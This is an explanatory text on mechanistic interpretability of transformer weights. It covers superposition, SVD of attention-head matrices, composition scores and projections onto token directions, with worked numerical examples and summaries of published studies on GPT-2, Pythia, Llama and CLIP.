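The MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters, cannot be multiplied out into a single matrix because their neurons apply a nonlinear function. ReLU, a simpler function of this kind than GeLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1, outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If we described this neuron with one fixed weight from each input to the output, both weights would have to be zero because either input alone gives 0, and the description would then wrongly predict 0 when both inputs are 1.

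For a given text, a researcher can record which ReLU neurons are active and treat the layer as linear, similar to holding attention weights fixed. But this linear description applies only when the same neurons are active, and in a large model, neurons can be active in a vast number of combinations.

The MLP layers also change what the heads read. By layer 50 of GPT-3, the stream holds the outputs of 49 attention layers and 49 MLP layers as well as the token's embedding. The expanded OV matrix W_U W_OV W_E describes only what a head in layer 50 does with the embedding. After "D", "urs" and "ley", for example, such a head might read from the last position that these tokens name a member of the Dursley family, which is information that no token's embedding contains.

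By the later layers, a token's embedding may no longer be in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw neurons whose outgoing weights point almost opposite to their incoming weights, and heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token. They take both as hints that some units delete information from the stream to make room for later layers to write. A token's column in a late head's expanded matrix could then describe an input that the head hardly ever receives.

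A researcher could still read an MLP layer one neuron at a time. If W_I and W_M are the layer's input and output matrices, then in a one-layer model W_I W_E gives the current token's effect on each neuron, before GeLU. W_I W_OV W_E gives the effect of a token that a head attends to, and W_U W_M gives each neuron's effect on the logits. This last product also works for the final MLP layer of any transformer, since only normalisation and the unembedding come after that layer. In deeper layers, a researcher could describe each neuron in terms of earlier neurons, much as *Visualizing Weights* described a car detector in terms of windows and wheels. Because of the nonlinearity, the researcher would have to stop at every MLP layer and say what its neurons stand for. This would be slow but possible if each neuron had one meaning.

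### More features than dimensions

A space with 768 dimensions can fit at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, each feature gets its own direction, but the directions overlap, so an active feature also looks like a weak signal from several others. This is called interference. If most features are absent most of the time, the benefit of storing more features can outweigh the interference.

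In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each network compresses a list x of feature values to a shorter vector h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In one experiment there were 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature counted 0.7 times as much in the loss as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and left out the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A network without the ReLU never stored more than five, however rare the features were.

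The smallest example that will be useful later has three features in two dimensions. The columns of W are unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two different columns is −1/2, so WᵀW has ones on its diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. We leave out b and read the features back with ReLU(WᵀWx). If only the first feature is active, with strength t > 0, then WᵀWx = (t, −t/2, −t/2). ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero and returns (t, 0, 0), which is the input. The same holds for the other two features by symmetry.

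| Input x | WᵀWx | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When two features are equally strong, each is recovered at half its strength, and a weak feature can be lost entirely when a strong one is also active. When all three are equally active, h is zero, and Shi and colleagues note that no method could distinguish this input from an empty one.

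These failures are rare if the features are rare. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active on about 0.03 percent of inputs. A network that gave two features their own dimensions and dropped the third would be wrong on 1 percent of inputs, though it would never confuse the two it kept.

Training can find this arrangement by itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that a feature gets as

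D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one and the sum includes j = i. In the triangle, each feature gets 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the three together use exactly two dimensions. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features clustered at exactly 2/3, and others at 1/2 (opposite pairs) or 3/4 (tetrahedra). They suspect that shapes this tidy are partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

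Superposition makes weights harder to read than arbitrary coordinates do, because no rotation can undo it. The first coordinate of h is x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2, a mixture of all three features. Two perpendicular axes can line up with at most one of the three feature directions, and the same is true of singular vectors, which are also perpendicular. Another difficulty is that the −1/2 entries in WᵀW look like connections between features, although the network's only task is to copy each input to its own output. Olah and colleagues argue that these apparent connections arise whenever two layers both hold features in superposition, and call them interference weights.

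These experiments on superposition used artificial data, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that large models use superposition, since a rotation can produce them too. The number of token embeddings is stronger evidence. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 of them in 768 dimensions, so if each token's identity counts as a feature, most of these features must overlap with others. But this is also the easiest case for superposition, because only one token is present at each position. We can't use the same count to measure how much the deeper layers rely on superposition, because there is no agreed list of features for those layers.

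Features in superposition can still be recovered when few are active at once. Shi and colleagues cite results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements. If at most k of d features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(d/k) can be enough to recover them. In the triangle, anyone who knows the three columns can recover a single active feature by hand. But in a trained language model the columns are unknown, so a researcher has to find the directions before reading anything along them.

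### Behaviour shared between heads

Attention heads can share work in a similar way. A single head cannot raise "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" without also raising the two wrong phrases. Two heads can do it together. Suppose head 1 gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6 when the current token is "in" and 0.2 when it is "at", and that attending fully to "keep" adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and −1 to that of "bay". Head 2 does the reverse. With these invented numbers, the heads add:

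| Text so far | Word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | "mind" | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 1.6 |
| keep … in | "bay" | 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0 |
| keep … at | "mind" | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 | 0 |
| keep … at | "bay" | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 1.6 |

Someone who read only head 1 would conclude that the model has mistakenly learned "keep … at mind". But the other head cancels this mistake exactly, and neither head contains either phrase by itself.

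This example has as many heads as phrases, so the model could have used one head for each. If useful attention behaviours outnumber the heads, some heads must take part in several behaviours, and a behaviour may exist only as a sum over heads. A model may also use several heads for one behaviour because each head can carry so little information. Elhage and colleagues note that a model sometimes uses a second head with the same attention pattern to move more information. In GPT-2 small, four heads together reduce attention to a repeated name.

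When heads attend to the same positions, a researcher can add their OV matrices and read the sum as one larger head. This doesn't work for the two heads above, because their attention weights differ. Adding the matrices also requires knowing which heads belong together, and GPT-3 has 9,216 heads.

### Circuits that survive in large models

Some of the small-model findings carry over to large models. The product of an early head's OV matrix and a later head's QK matrix still describes a direct connection between them, however many MLP layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads, and that K-composition with a previous-token head is again the basic building block. They also found other interpretable circuits involving only attention heads and embeddings.

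Such circuits avoid most of the obstacles. An induction head compares one token with another, so its expanded matrices have readable rows and columns, and its main path passes through no MLP neuron. Induction heads in larger models can still be more complicated, for example by matching several preceding tokens instead of one. Many heads also exchange information with the MLP layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that reading attention alone can account for less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters.

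## Low-rank approximation: the singular vectors of weight matrices

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a matrix decomposition would summarise the billions of entries in a head's expanded matrices. The standard choice is singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no text or training and ranks a matrix's directions by how strongly the matrix stretches them. It's much less clear that these are the directions the model uses.

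### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

SVD writes any matrix W of rank r as a sum of r rank-one matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ.

The right singular vectors v_k are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the left singular vectors u_k. The singular values σ_k are positive and in descending order. Since Wx = Σ_k σ_k (v_k · x) u_k, each piece multiplies the component of x along v_k by σ_k and produces that much output along u_k.

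Take the matrix with rows (6, 2) and (5.5, 6). It sends v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) to (6, 8), which is 10 times u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). It sends v₂ = (0.6, −0.8) to (2, −1.5), which is 2.5 times u₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The singular values are therefore 10 and 2.5, and the two pieces add up to the original matrix:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 u₁v₁ᵀ | (4.8, 3.6) | (6.4, 4.8) |
| 2.5 u₂v₂ᵀ | (1.2, −1.6) | (−0.9, 1.2) |
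| Sum | (6, 2) | (5.5, 6) |

Truncation keeps the pieces with the largest singular values and drops the rest. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of the same rank is closer to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. In the example, the squared entries add up to 106.25 and the second piece accounts for 6.25 of that, so the first piece keeps 94 percent. But the truncated matrix sends (0.6, −0.8) to zero instead of (2, −1.5). This measure of closeness weights all input directions equally, so a model whose inputs mostly lay along v₂ would lose nearly all of the matrix's output.

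For the matrix W_OV = W_O W_V, which acts on column vectors, the right singular vectors are what a head reads and the left ones are what it writes. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces, and at position i it adds

Σ_j A_ij Σ_k σ_k (v_k · x_j) u_k.

Many papers write the residual stream as row vectors and multiply from the other side, which swaps left and right singular vectors, so it is safer to call v_k the reading vector and u_k the writing vector. The attention score splits in the same way, into Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j), so for a QK matrix u_k applies to the current position i and v_k to the earlier position j. Changing the sign of both u_k and v_k leaves their term the same, so SVD does not determine which end of a direction is positive.

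SVD removes two of the obstacles to reading a large model. The 64 coordinates inside a head no longer matter, because SVD uses only the product of W_O and W_V. The stream's arbitrary axes don't matter either, because rotating the stream rotates the singular vectors with it and leaves the singular values unchanged. SVD also leaves less to read, since the OV matrices of GPT-3 have about 1.2 million pieces, compared with 2.3 × 10^13 expanded entries. The vectors still have no labels. The usual way to label a writing vector is to multiply it by the unembedding and list the highest-scoring tokens.

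Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of every factor to be zero or positive, so its pieces can't cancel one another. Unlike singular vectors, they don't have to be perpendicular. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), SVD gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one, which point along the average of the rows and the difference between them. NMF can return the rows themselves, though other answers fit equally well.

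In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to reduce many neurons of an image-recognition network to a few groups. Those neurons have ReLU outputs, so their activations are never negative and their axes are meaningful. A transformer's residual stream can take negative values, and its axes are arbitrary. Rotating the axes changes which entries of an OV matrix are negative, so the result of applying NMF to the raw matrix would depend on the choice of axes.

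### Topics in the late heads of GPT-2

Researchers first used SVD on language models to look for topics. In 2022 Millidge and Black reported that the writing vectors of OV matrices tend to be interpretable when translated into tokens, and that in some heads most of these vectors concern a single topic. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, checked this in GPT-2 small and also looked at the reading vectors. For each piece, he listed the tokens closest to the reading vector and to the writing vector.

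The result depended heavily on the layer. Molina saw no interpretable pattern in any head of layer 0, the first. In layer 5 he found one interpretable head, which dealt with politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last, nine of the twelve heads were interpretable. One dealt with jobs and industries, and its pieces mapped "Dairy" to "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture) and "trading" to "Sales". Others dealt with gendered words, place names, people's names or punctuation.

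Molina also passed the 100 most common English nouns through the same heads, and the outputs of the layer 11 heads fitted the topics he had seen in their singular vectors. However, this only checks the weights against themselves. He removed nothing from the model, and he judged by eye which lists of tokens formed a pattern. The failure in layer 0 may also be due more to the labels than to the vectors. Tokens are natural labels for a late head's output because the unembedding soon reads it, whereas an early head's output is mostly used by later layers.

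The QK matrices were less interpretable. Some pieces in layer 0 connected programming terms such as "import" with "Python", but Molina could not identify a speciality for any head. In the last layer, the vectors for the current position had the same topics as the OV matrices, but the vectors for the earlier position showed no clear pattern.

### Finding the channel between two heads

Merullo and colleagues instead used singular vectors to find out how one head passes information to another. They started from the known circuit in GPT-2 small for the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. In this circuit, a duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred before and passes this information to the four inhibition heads, which reduce a later head's attention to the repeated name. That later head, called the mover head, copies whichever name it attends to into the prediction.

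Merullo and colleagues found that the composition score was mostly noise in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads known to communicate should have high scores, but they did not reliably score higher than a random pair. The researchers then calculated the score for each of a head's 64 pieces separately. With the mover head, one piece of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's pieces. In all four inhibition heads, one or two pieces similarly stood out. The duplicate-token head in layer 3 communicated with the inhibition heads through two pieces.

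The algebra explains why splitting the head helps. For a piece σ_k u_k v_kᵀ of the earlier head and a later QK matrix W′_QK, the Q-composition score is

‖W′_QKᵀ u_k‖ / ‖W′_QK‖_F,

because σ_k appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The square of the whole head's score is the average of the squared scores of its pieces, weighted by σ_k². Suppose all 64 singular values are equal, one piece scores 0.5 and the other 63 score 0.1. The whole head then scores √((0.25 + 63 × 0.01)/64) = 0.117, which is barely more than the 0.1 it would score without the channel.

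Merullo and colleagues also tried removing all but one piece from each inhibition head. In the intact model, the mover head's attention to "Mary" exceeded its attention to the first "John" by 0.7. The difference fell to 0.3 when they kept the best-scoring piece in each head, and to 0.04 when they kept the piece with the largest singular value. Ordinary truncation keeps the pieces with the largest singular values, so it would have removed nearly all of the mechanism.

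To learn what the pieces encode, they replaced an inhibition head's output with a chosen multiple of one writing vector. They used 200 sentences, and the repeated name came first in half of them. Moving the output one way along the vector made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second. The piece therefore encodes a position in the list of names, whatever the names are. Vectors from random heads or from other pieces did not have this effect. For the duplicate-token head, a change within the plane of its two pieces also controlled which name the mover head avoided.

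The same channel seems to limit how well GPT-2 small handles longer lists. In what Merullo and colleagues call the laundry list task, the text lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. One direction could steer the mover head only to the first or the last object. Three inhibition pieces span a space in which each object has its own region, but the regions become small and broken up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the pieces to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy on three objects from 64 to 86 percent. With eight objects, the edited model reached about 51 percent, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. These results are evidence about what the channel does, but the method can't be used to improve the model because the experimenters had to know the answer to choose the region.

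Given one known inhibition piece, the scores were enough to identify most of the other heads in the circuit without running the model. Merullo and colleagues then searched for unknown connections to the mover head, and the highest score belonged to a piece of another head in layer 8. They had to run the model to learn that this head attends to nouns that suit the current verb. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35 percent of its attention to an earlier "book", but only about 5 percent to the noun when the verb didn't fit. Adding its writing vector to the stream raised the mover head's attention to the same word from 9 to 12 percent on average, but the effect was inconsistent. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate a connection, but it does not show what the connection is for or how much it matters.

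The method also missed the best-known connection, between a previous-token head and an induction head, because no single piece stood out in GPT-2 small. One likely reason is that an induction head has to recognise any token in the vocabulary, which takes many directions, whereas choosing between two names takes one. Merullo and colleagues found a similar inhibition channel in Pythia-160m, but they could not calculate Q- and K-composition scores in models that rotate queries and keys by position.

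### Comparing heads without their singular values

If the largest singular values don't point to the important pieces, it may be better to ignore singular values altogether. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare only the subspaces that two heads write to and read from. Let the columns of U be 64 perpendicular directions that span everything the first head can write, and let the columns of U′ do the same for everything that can affect the second head's queries. The projection kernel is

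PK = ‖UᵀU′‖_F² = Σ_i cos² θ_i,

where the θ_i are the angles between the two subspaces. If the subspaces share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is 10. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have an expected PK of 64²/768, or about 5.3.

Suppose one head writes along e₁ with strength 10 and along e₂ with strength 1, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular directions. A later head reads e₂ and e₃ with equal strength. The composition score is 1/(√101 × √2) = 0.07. Swapping the first head's two strengths raises the score to 0.70. PK is 1 in both cases because the heads share one direction, e₂.

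To test the projection kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues checked whether high-scoring pairs of heads in GPT-2 small tend to contain the 36 heads with a known role in circuits like the one for names. They ranked all pairs by score and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25, since 36 of the model's 144 heads have a known role, so the composition score did hardly better than chance.

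Ignoring the singular values accounts for only part of the improvement, since a version of the composition score that uses W_O and W_Q directly, without W_V and W_K, reached 0.303. For V-composition, the projection kernel did worse than three of the four alternatives. It came first on average in two other models with fewer than a billion parameters, BLOOM-560M (0.268) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.251). The benchmark also tests only whether a measure finds heads that researchers already know from one task.

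Using the kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a head in layer 4 whose role they had not known. It had unusually strong connections with many earlier and later heads. When they ran the model, they found that each token attends mainly to itself in this head. The head may therefore relay information from earlier heads to later ones, but the residual stream already does that, and they leave open what the head contributes.

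### How many pieces a task needs

Merullo and colleagues chose their pieces by looking at connections. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead let an optimiser choose which pieces GPT-2 small needs for a task. They applied SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head and to the input and output matrices of every MLP layer, after adding the bias terms to each matrix. Each piece received a mask m_k between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, the piece acted with weight m_k on the current text and with weight 1 − m_k on a corrupted version of it, in which a small change makes a different answer correct. The optimiser adjusted only the masks, and minimised

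KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ_k m_k.

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions agree, and the second term pushes masks towards zero. The tasks were choosing the right name, a number greater than an earlier one, and a pronoun such as "he" or "she".

| Task | Pieces removed | KL divergence | Accuracy with masks / full model | Exact match with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
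| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is strong, but on the greater-than task the masked model matched the full model only a third of the time. On all three tasks, the chosen pieces reproduced the full model's predictions much better than pieces selected at random or by largest singular value and used in the same way.

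Different directions within a single head seemed to have different functions. In one of the mover heads in layer 9, the seventh direction gave names an average value of +3.52 and words for actions −4.44. The 28th gave high values to names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" received 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. The direction with the largest singular value responded mainly to the first token of the text, whatever the text's source. Ahmad and colleagues also found directions that favour "he" or "she", and they could flip the model's choice between the two every time by changing one number.

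A sparse mask doesn't show that singular vectors are the right units, because the masks were trained only over those vectors. If the task depends on only a few dimensions of a head, masks over some other set of 64 perpendicular directions might also be sparse. Training the same masks on a random rotation of the directions would be a more direct test. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to separate functions, and that the masks don't establish what each direction causes.

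### Labelling an image model without images

In CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space, singular vectors are easier to label because any phrase can serve as a label. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied the image half of a version with 24 layers of 16 heads. They projected the 64 writing vectors of each head in the last four layers into the shared space. A vector for a red apple might be close to both "red" and "apple" without matching either, so they described each vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday terms. Their algorithm adds one concept at a time, giving priority to concepts that account for the part of the vector not yet described and also resemble those already chosen.

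Many descriptions are easy to recognise. The first vector of one head combined "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it represents pairs. The descriptions were produced without images, but the images closest to a vector usually fitted its description. Even sums of 50 concepts did not reproduce every vector exactly, but when Gentile and colleagues replaced the original vectors in the last layer with these reconstructions, the model classified images almost as well as before.

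Gentile and colleagues tested the labels by deleting singular vectors from CLIP. They used the Waterbirds dataset, which shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat. CLIP tends to rely on the background. A language model read the labels and picked out the vectors about backgrounds, and the researchers set the singular values of those vectors to zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 percent, and accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 47.9 to 70.6 percent. Deleting the same number of random vectors lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1 percent, while an earlier method that deletes whole heads raised it to 68.0 percent.

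Other edits achieved much less. Deleting the vectors for nudity and violence raised the rate at which the model returned safe images for unsafe captions only from 29.3 to 29.5 percent. Strengthening the vectors related to a classification task added at most one percentage point. The background result is still among the best evidence for singular vectors, because the labels came from the weights alone and predicted what a deletion would do. The result may not carry over to the middle layers of a language model, where there is no shared space from which to get the labels.

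### Are these the model's own directions?

Suppose a head should attend to an earlier position with feature g whenever the current position has feature f. The simplest QK matrix for this is s f gᵀ, where s is the strength, and its singular vectors are exactly f and g. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) treats even one such match in a trained model as needing explanation, and a match for several features at once as a further surprise. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so several features can match them only if the features are nearly perpendicular too.

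Singular vectors can differ from a head's features when those features aren't orthogonal. Suppose a head matches f₁ = (1, 0) with itself and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with itself, both at strength 1. The QK matrix f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and its singular vectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ instead of along the features themselves. A dominant feature can still closely match a singular vector even when weaker ones don't. If we raise the strength of f₁ to 10, the first singular vector comes within 3 degrees of f₁, but the second must be perpendicular to the first, which puts it about 40 degrees from f₂.

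The 2026 paper adds an attention head to a toy model like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* and proves conditions under which singular vectors match features. It derives predictions that can be tested without knowing the features, and reports that they hold in GPT-2 and Pythia. This is evidence that some singular vectors match features in trained models, but not that all of them do. The argument also assumes that features are directions and that activations are sums of them.

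Merullo and colleagues compared singular vectors with a fitted vector more directly, for one behaviour. They took two sentences that differ only in which name is correct, and copied the activity along the inhibition pieces from one to the other. The model's preference for the original name fell by 97.5 percent, and in 35 percent of cases it switched to the other name. Makelov and colleagues had earlier used gradient descent to find the single vector that works best for this task, and the corresponding figures were 111.5 and 45.1 percent (a fall of more than 100 percent reverses the preference). The singular vectors came close although nobody had fitted them to the task. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Merullo and colleagues used several pieces and knew which heads to look at.

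A further problem is that equal singular values leave the vectors undefined. The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows this. The matrix W that stores the features has rows (1, −1/2, −1/2) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2). Multiplying out gives

WWᵀ = 1.5 I,

where I leaves every vector unchanged. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, so both equal √1.5, or about 1.22. Now choose any two perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ in the plane, and let v_k = Wᵀu_k / √1.5. The vectors v₁ and v₂ have length one and are perpendicular, because v₁ · v₂ = u₁ᵀWWᵀu₂ / 1.5 = u₁ · u₂ = 0. The pieces add up to

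√1.5 (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ) = (u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ) W = W.

Every perpendicular pair is therefore a valid answer, and the pair that a program returns has no special meaning.

Singular values in a trained matrix are never exactly equal, but when they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can turn the singular vectors a long way. If we lengthen the first column of W by 1 percent, the first writing vector points exactly along feature 1. If we lengthen the second column instead, it points along feature 2, which lies on a line 60 degrees away. Pieces with similar singular values are therefore usually treated as a group, since the subspace they span is stable even when the individual vectors aren't. The projection kernel takes this furthest by using the whole 64-dimensional subspace, but a subspace has no single meaning to read off.

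A simpler weakness of ranking pieces by singular value is that it ignores the size of the input. Each piece adds σ_k times the input along v_k, times the attention, to the stream. With an attention of 1, a piece with a singular value of 10 and an input of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with a singular value of 2.5 and an input of 2 contributes 5. In the results on GPT-2 small, too, the size of the singular value was a poor guide to a piece's importance for a task. Defenders of the method therefore select pieces by composition scores or learned masks instead. But learning a mask requires text, and composition scores have worked best where researchers already knew one end of the connection.

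The number of pieces can't exceed the rank either. W stores three features but has rank two, so SVD returns two pieces. If we choose u₁ = (1, 0), which is the direction of feature 1, the other writing vector is (0, 1) and the reading vectors are

v₁ = (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), v₂ = (0, 0.71, −0.71).

The three features play identical roles and none of them is a contrast, but someone who trusted these pieces would conclude that the matrix stores "feature 1 rather than the others" and "feature 2 rather than feature 3". The direction that separates names from actions in GPT-2 small has the same form, with positive values for one group and negative values for the other. It may be a distinction that the model makes, or two separate features that SVD had to represent with a single direction.

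A single head may have fewer functions than its rank allows. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces, and the inhibition heads seem to use only one or two of them to pass on the choice of name. But if a head has more functions than pieces, some pieces must mix functions. Gentile and colleagues allow for this by describing each vector with several concepts, which labels the mixture but doesn't separate its parts. To give each function its own piece, a decomposition of such a head needs more pieces than the rank, and they cannot all be perpendicular.

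## Projection onto directions chosen in advance

SVD takes its directions from the matrix and leaves the researcher to label them afterwards. We can also start with the labels, by choosing directions whose meaning we already know and asking what the matrix does between them. If a is an input direction and b is an output direction, the answer is one number:

bᵀWa.

Projecting an OV matrix onto an input direction a and an output direction b gives the amount the head adds along b when it attends fully to a position with one unit of a. For a QK matrix, the projection gives the amount that one unit of b at the current position and one unit of a at an earlier position together add to the attention score.

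Suppose the matrix from the SVD example, with rows (6, 2) and (5.5, 6), is a head's OV matrix. Let the input direction for "France" be a = (0.6, 0.8), and let the output directions for "Paris" and "Rome" be (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Then Wa = (5.2, 8.1), and the two projections are

Paris: 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.6 × 8.1 = 9.02

Rome: 0.8 × 5.2 − 0.6 × 8.1 = −0.70.

When the head attends to "France", it strongly raises "Paris" and slightly lowers "Rome".

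In terms of singular vectors, bᵀWa = Σ_k σ_k (b · u_k)(v_k · a), so no pair of directions can give more than the largest singular value, which is 10 here. SVD finds the pairs with the largest values, regardless of what they mean. Chosen directions have a meaning from the start, don't have to be perpendicular and can outnumber the rank of W, so each feature in superposition can have its own direction.

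If the columns of A are several input directions and the columns of B are several output directions, BᵀWA is a table with one number for each input-output pair. The expanded matrices are tables of this kind with a direction for every token, except that token vectors don't have length one.

### Tokens as directions

The vocabulary is the most obvious source of labelled directions. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after any layer by the unembedding, as if that layer were the last. The highest-scoring tokens show what the model would predict at that point.

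The logit lens projects activations onto the vocabulary. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to all the weights of a transformer. Projecting an MLP neuron's outgoing weights onto the vocabulary gives a list of tokens it promotes, and projecting its incoming weights gives a list of tokens it responds to. For attention heads, Dar and colleagues used the expanded matrices, but in pretrained models with many layers and MLPs.

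They justify this with a change of coordinates. Let z = W_U x be the token scores of a stream vector x, and let L be a matrix that undoes the unembedding, so that L W_U = I. Then x = Lz, and the attention score becomes

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = z_iᵀ (Lᵀ W_QK L) z_j.

We can therefore describe a head exactly, apart from normalisation, as acting on token scores. But the same identity holds for any set of vectors that spans the stream, so it doesn't show that tokens are good labels. In practice, Dar and colleagues also replaced L with W_Uᵀ, because people read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and with the exact inverse those top entries represent the whole vector poorly.

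Evidence for token labels therefore has to come from experiments. Dar and colleagues chose a few of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium and found that they linked pairs of tokens related by gender, geography or spelling. They also showed neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights both match tokens about months or organs, but drew these examples from the roughly 5 percent of neurons whose incoming and outgoing token lists overlap most. In a more systematic test on 60 film reviews, the tokens promoted by a layer's most active weights overlapped more with the tokens of that layer's output than with those of a randomly chosen stream vector.

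Token directions also make it possible to compare the weights of different models. Dar and colleagues compared copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. The weights of two copies showed no recognisable correspondence until they were projected onto the vocabulary, after which each layer in one copy tended to match the same layer in the other. We would expect this if each model's axes are arbitrary but the relation of its weights to tokens is not.

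Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used the approach to test heads for named relations. They collected token pairs for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital, and calculated each head's expanded OV matrix. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k tokens whose logits the head raises most when it attends to s. They used k = 10 for most relations, or 25 in Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as performing a relation if it scored at least 15 percent, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

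They then ran six models with up to 70 billion parameters on texts such as "This is a document about England" to test whether the heads behaved as predicted from their weights. In Llama 3.1-8B, the score computed from the weights had a correlation of 0.85 with the heads' output for matching a country to its capital. The correlation was above 0.7 for most relations, but only about 0.45 for matching a work to its location. For finding a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the text too.

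Removing the heads gives stronger evidence. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia 12B on four relations:

| Relation | Full model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the heads for capitals hardly changed accuracy on other relations (0.89 before and 0.90 after). Removing the heads for comparatives lowered it from 0.92 to 0.63, so those heads evidently affect other relations too. Because Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time, the results support the ranking as a whole but don't confirm the label of any single head. In the Llama 3.1 models the drops were often smaller, though for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded the drops in both comparisons.

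### Waves in a network that adds

When a task has a known structure, researchers can use mathematics to choose the directions. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to return the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The model has a stream of 128 numbers, four heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and its tokens are the numbers 0 to 112 and an equals sign.

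A row of the embedding matrix has one entry for each number, and the entries look unrelated. They become readable if we write the row as a sum of waves. With four numbers, for example, the row (2, 1, −2, −1) is 2 × (1, 0, −1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0, −1), which is twice a cosine wave plus a sine wave. All the other waves have zero weight. This change of basis is the Fourier transform, and each wave is a direction in the space of tokens.

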